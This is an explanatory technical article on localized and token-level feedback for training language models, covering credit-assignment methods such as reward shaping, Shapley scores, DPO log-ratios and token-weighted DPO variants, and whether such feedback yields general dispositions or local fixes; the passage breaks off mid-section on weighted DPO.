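# Does token-level feedback teach language models general dispositions or only local fixes?

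## What localized feedback is, and how a disposition differs from a local fix

Localized feedback is a training signal for language models that applies to part of a response, such as a word, a sentence, a step in a calculation, or a turn in a conversation. Sequence-level feedback, which is more common, gives one score or preference for the whole response. Localized feedback is attractive mainly because it also shows where a response went wrong, but its effect on the model's general behaviour is less obvious. Suppose annotators mark every false sentence in a few thousand answers and a developer trains a model on the marks. The model might become more careful about facts, or it might just stop writing those sentences and similar ones. Nobody can mark every mistake in advance, so it matters a lot which of these happens.

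### How a model writes and how feedback changes it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Researchers call the model, seen as this rule for choosing the next token, a policy, and write it π. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is a product with one factor per token:

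$$\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2}) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before that position, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same weights produce every factor for every prompt, so the sentence an annotator marked has no separate set of its own.

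Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from the web and fine-tune it on example questions and answers. People then compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. The fine-tuned model, now called the policy, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A strong language model can replace the human judges, and a program can check results in mathematics or code. The reward usually applies to the response as a whole.

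### From whole responses down to single tokens

An example adapted from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, will serve throughout. A user asks for the three most common gases in Earth's atmosphere, and the model answers in five sentences:

1. Gravity holds a layer of gases around the Earth.
2. Nitrogen makes up most of dry air.
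3. Oxygen comes second.
4. Carbon dioxide comes third.
5. The amount of water vapour varies with place and weather.

Sentence 4 is false, since the third gas is argon. A judge of the whole answer might give it a middling score, or prefer a rival answer, and nothing in that verdict points to sentence 4. A judge who marks sentence 4 as false and leaves the rest alone has supplied the location too. Between the whole response and the single token there are several grades:

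| Grade | What receives its own label | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | The complete answer | "Mostly good", or "worse than answer B" |
| Turn | One reply or action in a longer exchange | This reply, apart from later ones |
| Step | One move in a chain of reasoning | A line of working that ranks carbon dioxide above argon |
| Sentence | One sentence | Sentence 4 |
| Span | Any run of consecutive tokens | "Carbon dioxide" |
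| Token | Every token separately | A low score for "Carbon", a neutral one for "Oxygen" |

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, use "sentence-level" for feedback on a complete response, though a newcomer would take it to mean feedback on individual sentences. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines two other common terms: an outcome reward model scores the whole response, while a process reward model scores each reasoning step.

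Finer feedback has drawbacks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that denser rewards speed up learning but can miss the quality of the whole, and that someone has to decide what counts as a "step". Liu and colleagues list a different hazard for each level of feedback. Token-level training is sensitive to noise in single labels. Step-level training can improve individual steps while the whole solution becomes less coherent. Turn-level training can treat a good turn in a failed conversation as a mistake. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues for combining sentence-level and token-level feedback. It argues that sentences carry the logic of a response and tokens carry its precision, and that spreading a reward evenly over tokens dilutes the signal.

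*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes three sources of token-level labels. People can mark the text. A stronger model can edit or criticize it, and developers can convert the edits into token scores. A reward model can also infer token scores from whole-response labels alone.

Marking specific spans adds little time to human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in long answers and to tick reasons. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans per response. Choosing the better of two responses took 419 seconds alone and 455 seconds when annotators also marked up both responses, an increase of 9%.

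Annotators in that study had negligible agreement on exact spans and reasons, but moderate agreement on which response was better. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might well endorse marks that a colleague made. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) gives similar examples, in which annotators who saw the same unsupported claim selected spans of different lengths, and some marked nothing. The argument seems right, but where a mark begins and ends still matters for training. If one annotator marks "Carbon dioxide", another marks "comes third" and a third marks the whole sentence, all with the same complaint, a method that applies feedback only to marked tokens will treat the three marks differently. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on exact boundaries but reasonably high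 agreement on whether a given sentence contained a factual error, so they gave factual feedback at the sentence level.

### From a judgment to a change in the weights

Two families of algorithm turn judgments into weight changes. In policy-gradient training, the policy writes a response and the algorithm then makes each token in it more or less likely:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

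The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so that token $y_t$ becomes more probable in that context. The number $A_t$ sets how far to move, and a negative value reverses the direction. It is the advantage, meaning how much better this token turned out than the policy's average from the same point:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In this formula, *s* is the prompt plus the text so far, and *a* is the next token. *Q* is the expected reward after choosing that token, and *V* is the expected reward before choosing it.

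Localized and whole-response feedback differ in how they estimate the advantage. Say the policy writes four answers to the atmosphere question. Three name argon and get a reward of 1, and the false one above gets 0. A simple method that Lambert describes compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others, so the false answer has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1 and each correct answer has 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Methods like this, which lack a separate network for estimating *V*, give every token in a response the same advantage, so training discourages "Nitrogen" in the false answer as strongly as "Carbon dioxide".

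Giving every token in an answer the same advantage can still concentrate the update where the answers differ. If all four answers open with the same three sentences, word for word, the pushes on those sentences cancel (−1 + 3 × 1/3 = 0), and a net push remains only from the point where the answers diverge. Real samples differ in wording, so the cancellation is rough and takes many samples. A mark on sentence 4 targets that sentence directly by giving it a negative advantage and the others zero.

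Training on any reward can go too far, so developers usually keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference model, and penalize drift away from it. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for it: the reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

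$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as *P* puts more probability where *Q* put little. For example, suppose each gas is one token, and at the first word of sentence 4 the reference model gave "carbon dioxide" 60%, "argon" 30% and everything else 10%. If the trained policy gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, the divergence at that position is about 0.61. Measuring the divergence at each position therefore shows where in a text the policy has changed.

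The other family is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way to skip the reward model. It trains directly on pairs, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\left[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\right]\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $d(y)$ is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the policy gives response *y* divided by the probability that the reference model gives it, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability, relative to the reference model, compared with the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates.

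DPO compares whole responses, but the choice of pairs can make its feedback localized. If we pair the atmosphere answer with a copy that has "Argon" in sentence 4, the first three sentences contribute identical terms to both sides, and these cancel exactly. CH-Wang and colleagues built similar training pairs by having the model rewrite one disliked span at a time. They found that plain DPO on such near-identical pairs could degenerate catastrophically, and used a variant. One likely reason is that the loss rewards only a gap between the probabilities of the two responses. As Lambert notes, DPO often lowers both probabilities, the rejected response's more, and the lost probability shifts to other responses.

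### Tests that separate a disposition from a local fix

A local fix is a change confined to passages that closely resemble the marked ones. A disposition is a tendency that appears on new prompts, in new domains and without whatever cue was present in training. After training on the atmosphere answer and others like it, someone could check for each as follows:

- New prompts on the same topic. Ask which gas follows oxygen in dry air, or ask for the composition of air as a table. A policy that still names carbon dioxide has learned little more than to avoid one string of words.
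- New topics. Ask for the third-longest river or the third president of some country. Improvement here can't come from having learned about argon.
- New kinds of task. Have the policy summarize a report, or state whether the code it wrote passed its tests. If the training taught accuracy, false statements should get rarer here too.
- The cue removed. If every training prompt included "check each fact", drop the instruction and see whether the behaviour survives.
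- Side effects on unmarked text. Compare sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5 before and after training, along with answers to unrelated questions. Ask about Mars, where carbon dioxide really is the most common gas. A policy that has become reluctant to mention carbon dioxide will get this wrong.

A local fix passes at most the first test, while a disposition should pass the first four. The side-effects test checks whether either one has unwanted effects.

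Few experiments run the whole set of tests. CH-Wang and colleagues had people compare their trained models' responses to 40 held-out prompts. The model trained on span-by-span rewrites reached an Elo rating (a score computed from head-to-head wins) of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on ordinary preferences. The benefit therefore extended to new prompts, but an overall preference can't show which of the marked faults went away, or whether the model would do better on a different kind of task.

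A model can even improve on material like its training data while getting much worse on other material. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets using absolute directions, such as north and east, and then had to use left and right. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples, improved performance with absolute directions. With left and right, it cut per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. A test that used only absolute directions would not have revealed the problem with supervised fine-tuning.

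The cue-removed test has a real example in a deployed product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI applied only when the prompt asked for that personality. During training, creature words became more common with that prompt and rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. This shows that rewarding a behavior only under an explicit cue can also make it more common without the cue. It isn't direct evidence about token-level marks, because the reward scored whole outputs, and OpenAI thinks that reusing model-written text in later training helped the habit spread.

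It also shows why a pass-or-fail verdict is too crude. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per reply as elsewhere. The habit had spread to other replies but was still heavily concentrated in the Nerdy ones, where it had been rewarded.

In-context carry-over can also look like learning. If the user replies that the third gas is argon, the model will probably get it right for the rest of the conversation, but its weights haven't changed. The correction is now part of the text that every later token depends on, and it disappears when a new conversation starts. Carry-over can happen within a single answer too. If someone replaces sentence 4 with a true sentence, the model may well write a different sentence 5. An experiment that measures improvement with the correction still in the prompt can't distinguish carry-over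 from a local fix or a disposition, so the test should use a fresh context.

### Why either outcome could be the right one

When feedback teaches a rule of style, it has usually failed if the model applies the rule outside the intended context. A developer who flags exclamation marks in legal summaries probably doesn't want them removed from birthday messages too. OpenAI wanted playful metaphors from users' Nerdy assistant, but they also appeared everywhere else, at a lower rate.

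Honesty, by contrast, requires a general disposition. A model that stops inventing facts about the atmosphere but still invents them about rivers has not become honest in any useful sense, and the invented facts that matter most are likely to be ones no annotator saw.

A label looks the same whether it is meant to teach a disposition or a local fix. A negative label on "Carbon dioxide comes third" is equally consistent with "the third gas is argon", "check rankings before stating them", "avoid carbon dioxide" and "be vaguer". Annotators can record their reasons, as they did for CH-Wang and colleagues, but that method gave the reasons to the model that rewrote the text. The policy trained only on the resulting pairs, so the reasons could affect its weights only through the differences between the two texts in each pair.

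## Turning one judgment of a whole response into token scores

Several methods compute token scores from judgments of whole responses, which lets developers give localized feedback without paying people to mark text. The scores determine which tokens training makes more or less likely, so a method that gives low scores to the wrong tokens can teach the model the wrong behavior even when the judgment is correct.

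### Why one verdict leaves the scores open

Suppose a judge gives a four-segment response a total reward of 1. The segment scores have to add up to 1, but infinitely many sets of four numbers do that. For example:

- (0, 0, 0, 1) pays the whole reward at the end, as ordinary training with a reward model does.
- (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) pays every segment equally.
- (1, −1, 0, 1) rewards segments 1 and 4, penalizes segment 2 and ignores segment 3.

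If the response solves a maths problem, the scores (1, −1, 0, 1) could accurately describe a good plan, a slip, a neutral remark and a correction, or they could be meaningless. Verdicts on more responses help to show which segments tend to go with success, but they cannot determine how to divide the score within a response, because assigning the whole score to the end of each response is consistent with any set of verdicts.

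### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem long before language models. They added small rewards for progress to speed up learning, but sometimes the learner kept collecting those rewards repeatedly. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) explains that when reaching a place earns a bonus, a learner can gain more reward by returning there repeatedly unless leaving carries a matching penalty.

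Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before token *t*. Then add the change in potential to each token's reward:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole response, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

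$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

The state $s_1$ is the prompt alone, so $\Phi(s_1)$ is the same for every response to that prompt. If $\Phi$ is also zero for every finished response, every response's total reward shifts by the same constant, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

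Grześ shows why the condition at the end matters with an example. One ending is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, and with a potential of 0 just before the end, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner picks the ending worth 0.

All three ways of scoring the four segments are shaped versions of one another. Starting from (0, 0, 0, 1), these potentials produce them:

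| Segment scores | Potential after each segment | Reward still to come, counting from each segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 1, −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

### DPO already implies token scores

DPO trains on comparisons of whole responses, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the resulting policy contains a score for every token. Their derivation starts from the policy that best trades off reward against drift from the reference model. That policy, π\*, satisfies

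$$\beta \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where *V\** is the best achievable reward from state *s* onwards, minus the drift penalty, and *Q\** is the corresponding quantity after choosing token *a*. For a token that leads to state *s′*,

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s')$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

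The left side compares two probabilities that anyone with both models can compute. The right side is the token's reward after shaping, with *V\** as the potential.

In the atmosphere question, the reference model gave "argon" 30% at the start of sentence 4. If a finished answer earns 1 for naming argon and 0 otherwise, and β is 1, then *V\** before the sentence is log(0.3*e* + 0.7), or about 0.42. It becomes 1 after "argon" and 0 after "carbon dioxide", so the two tokens score 0.58 and −0.42. The best policy raises "argon" to 53.8%, and log(0.538/0.30) is also 0.58. Sentences 1 to 3 score zero if they don't affect the chance of naming argon.

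The identity is exact only for the optimal policy. A trained DPO model approximates that policy, and how closely depends on the training data, as Rafailov and colleagues note. Their evidence that DPO assigns credit well is qualitative and comes from a few edited summaries, too few to show how often it works. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then edited a correct summary so that a $38,000 offer became $250,000 and an entry-level job became a management position. The token scores fell at both errors and changed little elsewhere.

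A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a token is a mistake. The average score over tokens sampled from the reference model is minus β times a KL divergence, so this average is negative wherever the policy differs from the reference model.

### Why the choice of scores still matters

With exact calculations, the choice of potential doesn't change the advantage. Shaping lowers both the reward still to come and its expected value by Φ(*s*), and the advantage is the difference between the two.

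Real training has to estimate the expected reward, often crudely. Suppose an algorithm takes the reward still to come at each segment and subtracts the average of those values across the response. Giving the whole reward at the end then produces no push on any segment. The equal scores produce pushes of +0.375, +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375, which favour early segments over late ones regardless of quality. The scores (1, −1, 0, 1) produce +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 and +0.25.

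A good potential can help for the same reason. If Φ is close to the true expected reward, each token's score is already close to its advantage, and little remains to estimate. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates include Φ. Unlimited training may correct a bad starting estimate, but language-model training uses limited samples and stops early.

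Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, provide direct evidence. They trained policies with one total reward paid out in different ways, and measured the reward on test prompts:

| Task | All at the end | Equal per token | By Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

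All three columns have the same best policy in theory, but their results differ a lot in practice. On the helpfulness task, giving every token an equal score did worse than giving a single reward at the end of the response.

### Changing the text and judging it again

Some token scores are causal, meaning they measure how the verdict would have changed if that part of the text had been different. Others only measure whether that part tends to accompany good or bad verdicts. For example, an apologetic opening may get a low score because apologetic answers are often wrong, even if removing the apology would not have changed the verdict.

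The most direct causal test is to remove text and ask the judge again. Cao and colleagues do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. Each segment receives its average contribution over every order in which the segments could be added:

$$\mathrm{SV}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{P}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

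Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of *N* segments, and *v*(*S*) is the reward model's score when blank spaces replace every segment outside *S*. Suppose two sentences together score 1, sentence 1 alone scores 0.6, and sentence 2 alone scores 0. Sentence 1 adds 0.6 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.8. Sentence 2 gets the remaining 0.2.

The method needs only a response and an existing reward model, and it returns positive or negative scores that add up to the original reward. In a film review that called some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving", the words about sitting through the scenes scored below zero and "moving" scored +4.0. A method that takes less compute, dividing the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, assigned much of the reward to the final full stop.

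Exact calculation takes twice as much computation with every added segment, so Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of segments. Even so, 1,000 training steps on a one-billion-parameter model took 48 GPU-hours with token scores. Scoring grammatical phrases instead took 7 hours and reached a similar reward, though they ran each version only once. In comparisons by a language-model judge, the resulting summaries beat those from end-of-response rewards 61.2% of the time. This gain is real but modest compared with the increase in reward from 1.60 to 4.35, so part of that increase probably reflects quirks of the reward model.

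These scores measure each segment's causal effect on the reward model's output, with two qualifications. Text full of blanks is unlike the reward model's usual input, so its output may be unreliable. A segment's score also depends on later text. If "ultimately" makes an earlier complaint less damaging, part of that benefit is counted in the complaint's score. Standard algorithms credit a token only with rewards from its own position onwards, so "ultimately" never receives that part. The equal totals guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but individual updates may not move towards it.

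*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) describes a related test for reasoning that masks a span of the model's working and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls. This is also an intervention, but it requires knowing the correct answer, and it measures the effect on the model's answer instead of on a judge.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, replace the repeated judging with a single calculation. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, which reads the response and one criterion and outputs "True" or "False". Inside the judge, a list of numbers called an embedding, $e_t$, represents each token. The method computes how the log-probability of the verdict *z* would respond to small changes in that embedding, and converts the result into a share of the reward:

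$$b_t = e_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\mathrm{judge}}(z), \qquad r_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}\; r$$

The number $b_t$ estimates how much support for the verdict would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming that support changes linearly as the embedding shrinks. The temperature τ controls how sharply the reward concentrates on a few tokens. One backward pass through the judge scores every token on one criterion.

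A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with token scores reached 44.5 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 39.5 for whole-response rewards. It also needed 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps to match whole-response rewards on two medical datasets. The formula for the token scores seems to matter, since variants that used only the size of the gradient reached 38.7 and 38.0 on HealthBench, slightly below whole-response training. The paper presents these variants as improvements over whole-response training, but the baseline row in its comparison repeats the untrained model's scores.

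Gradient scores only roughly approximate a causal test, since nobody changes the text. Converting them into shares also discards information. All shares are positive, so a single criterion can't give one sentence a positive score and another a negative one. If the atmosphere answer fails the criterion "names the third gas correctly", the reward and every token's score are zero. Tokens get negative scores only if the developer writes a negatively weighted criterion, such as "contains a false statement", and the judge answers "True". The algorithm also compares each token's remaining reward with an average over all positions, so it favours early tokens in successful answers, much as the equal scores did above.

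### Forecasting the verdict as the text unfolds

A different approach asks how each token changes the expected verdict. An ordinary reward model can't answer this, because its training uses only the output at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* adds two penalties during training. One applies when the output at an earlier token differs from the final score, and the other applies when neighbouring outputs differ from each other. The best way to reduce the first penalty is to output the average final score of responses that begin this way:

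$$r(x, y_{\leq k}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{\leq k}\right]$$

A token's score is the difference between this forecast just after it and just before it. The method uses the same preference pairs as an ordinary reward model and needs no extra network. Given only the first half of each response in a pair, the larger models picked the better one 88.9% of the time, up from 60.1%, while their accuracy on full responses stayed at about 93.5%. The smaller models gained less; one with 1.7 billion parameters went from 52.3% to 57.6%. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the forecast dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered afterwards.

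The same model can also replace the value network in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common policy-gradient algorithm that normally trains a separate network to estimate *V*. This cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19% but did not improve the trained policies.

Forecasts are correlational, so a phrase lowers the forecast if responses containing it usually turn out badly, even if the phrase isn't the cause. The forecast also depends on which model writes the rest of the response. A weak first paragraph can still get a high forecast if a strong model would make up for it later.

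Fresh rollouts, which are continuations that the policy samples from a given point, come closer to a causal answer. *VinePPO* (2024) samples several continuations from a partial solution and averages their rewards. The average is an unbiased estimate of *V* at that point, and the change in *V* across a step is the step's score. If 30% of continuations sampled before sentence 4 name argon and none sampled after "carbon dioxide" do, those words score −0.3. VinePPO beat ordinary PPO on several sets of maths problems, perhaps partly because PPO's value network ranked candidate steps barely better than chance.

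Estimating credit by sampling continuations requires a lot of extra text. Sampling 16 continuations from the start of each segment of a four-segment response produces 64 in total, and each estimated success rate can still have a standard error of 0.125, which is large enough to hide small contributions. *TPPO* (2026) avoids the extra continuations by improving the learned value network instead. *CREDO* (2026) proposes predicting credit from a written list of criteria and sampling continuations selectively to correct the predictions. Its estimates are correct on average under stated assumptions, but it is not yet known whether they improve task performance.

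A rollout score measures how much a step changes this policy's chance of success, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is true. A false sentence that the policy always corrects later will score zero, and so will a true sentence that doesn't affect that chance.

### Comparing two sets of probabilities

The DPO identity suggests a cheap source of token rewards. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) introduces Reinforced Token Optimization, or RTO, which first trains a DPO model on ordinary preference pairs and then uses its log-ratios as rewards in PPO. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, write the reward for token *t* as

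$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)} + \beta_3\, r(x,y)\,[t = T]$$

where every probability is conditional on the preceding text. The first term carries the DPO scores, the second limits drift, and the third adds the usual reward at the last token. The log-ratios and the final reward are two separate estimates of quality, so RTO doesn't merely divide up one reward. It keeps the original goal only as far as the two estimates agree.

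RTO scored 7.5 points higher than PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, both tests in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. In Jin and colleagues' maths experiments, RTO took 10 hours to train and PPO took about 7. In their coding experiments, RTO scored 87.8% against PPO's 84.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but 60.6% against PPO's 68.6% on MBPP, a similar set.

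DPO scores are correlational, because they reflect whatever distinguished chosen from rejected responses in the data. If the rejected answers were both false and badly formatted, the bad formatting may also lower the scores. The summary-editing demonstration suggests that the scores can still be used to find factual errors. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, though, DPO-style models were less accurate at comparing full responses. They picked the better one 78% to 84% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for standard reward models from the same starting points.

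Ratios can also become uninformative when the two models being compared are too similar. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) studied token weights based on how far the current policy has moved from the reference model at each token. Many developers train with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and adjusts a small add-on, so the two models stay close. Lafuente-Mercado argues that rescaling the tiny differences can then give tokens nearly equal weights or concentrate the credit on a few arbitrary tokens.

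*CoRT* applies the comparison to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good response. The policy first writes a response with the rubric in its prompt. Software then computes each token's probability again without the rubric, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, \text{rubric}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

CoRT turns these differences into bounded weights and multiplies the response's advantage by them. This requires one additional scoring pass, but no new text or extra judging. Across several models and instruction-following tests, CoRT outperformed GRPO, a policy-gradient method with one advantage per response, by an average of 4.4 percentage points. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) uses more compute because it trains a separate model to judge which tokens are relevant to each criterion. CoRT was competitive with such learned methods.

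The CoRT abstract fairly calls the differences a "proxy" for dependence on the rubric. Because they are measured by removing the rubric from the prompt, $\Delta_t$ shows whether the rubric made a token more likely, but not whether the token satisfied the rubric or changed the judge's verdict. If the rubric requires three gases in a numbered list, the numerals may have large differences and "carbon dioxide" almost none. *CriPO* (2026) found that a similar contrast on medical questions picked out formatting and connecting words as well as facts and numbers.

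In CoRT, the verdict on the whole response still determines whether tokens are reinforced or discouraged, and the weights only change how strongly. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) similarly replays an agent's turns with and without a rubric, but adds a correction to each token's advantage, so a large enough correction could reward a good token within a failed attempt. The accuracy of the comparison between the two replays therefore matters more, and *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* gives reason for caution. When a model rescored its own solution after being told it was right, and again after being told it was wrong, most affected tokens shifted in the same direction both times.

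### How far the gains bear on dispositions

Most of these results are higher rewards or better accuracy on tasks like those in training. They show that the scores helped the policy learn the task, but the policy could have learned it through many separate local fixes.

Zhang and colleagues went somewhat further by training on one dataset and testing on another. After training on one set of medical questions, their policy scored 42.1 on HealthBench, compared with 37.6 for whole-response rewards. The advantage carried over to new questions with different criteria, though only within medicine. A policy trained on open-ended science questions scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with 24.7% for whole-response rewards. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so we can infer little about transfer from the difference.

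Jin and colleagues modified RTO to put more weight on the spans where the policy's training loss was highest. They trained the policy on 10,000 maths examples and tested it on problems that included a Spanish translation and a different prompt format. Accuracy was up to 5.5 points higher than with standard RTO across five maths tests. This is evidence that reweighting spans needn't tie a skill to the exact form of the training prompts, though all five tests involved mathematical reasoning.

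## How token-level variants of DPO choose which words to train

DPO compares whole responses, so developers have to change its loss to make it focus on particular words. Since 2024, researchers have tried adding a penalty at every position, weighting tokens, training on only some of them, and comparing tokens directly. Most of these methods infer which tokens matter from the same whole-response preferences that DPO uses, so no one has to mark the important words.

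### Ordinary DPO gives every token the same weight

Let $u = \beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]$ be the margin inside the DPO loss. The gradient of the loss is then $-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla u$, as Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, write it. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each training step moves the policy's weights in this direction:

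$$\Delta\theta \propto \beta\,\sigma(-u)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

The factor outside the brackets depends on the pair as a whole, so it is the same for every token. Training pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one.

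Suppose the atmosphere answer loses to a differently worded answer that names argon. DPO pushes down the probability of the correct sentence "Nitrogen makes up most of dry air" with the same weight as the incorrect "Carbon dioxide comes third". If the winning answer contains a mistake, DPO pushes up the probability of that mistake.

Even with equal weights, DPO has more effect on tokens the policy gave a low probability, whether or not those tokens influenced the judge. The push on a token's raw score (the number that is converted into a probability) is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so a token at 30% gets 70 times the push of a token at 99%.

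### Pulling each position back towards the reference model

Zeng and colleagues noticed that DPO makes the policy drift from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, adds a measure of drift at every position:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(u - \alpha\beta\,[K(y_l) - K(y_w)]\right), \qquad K(y) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

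The better of its two versions treats $K(y_w)$ as a constant, so the extra term acts only on the rejected response. At each position, the term pulls the policy's probabilities back towards the reference model's, more strongly the further they have drifted. If DPO has lowered the probability of "Nitrogen", the term partly restores it.

However, the term applies to good and bad words alike. The reference model gave "carbon dioxide" a 60% probability at the start of sentence 4, and TDPO pulls the policy back towards that figure too. The term limits how far training lowers the probability of rejected responses, but it doesn't select which words should become less likely.

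Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Measured against the responses people had chosen, TDPO reached 67.3% accuracy and DPO 59.4%. TDPO's responses were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 versus 3.2 for DPO.

### Giving some tokens more weight

A more direct change is to multiply each token's log-ratio by its own weight before adding them up:

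$$u = \beta\sum_t w_{w,t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \beta\sum_t w_{l,t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t})}$$

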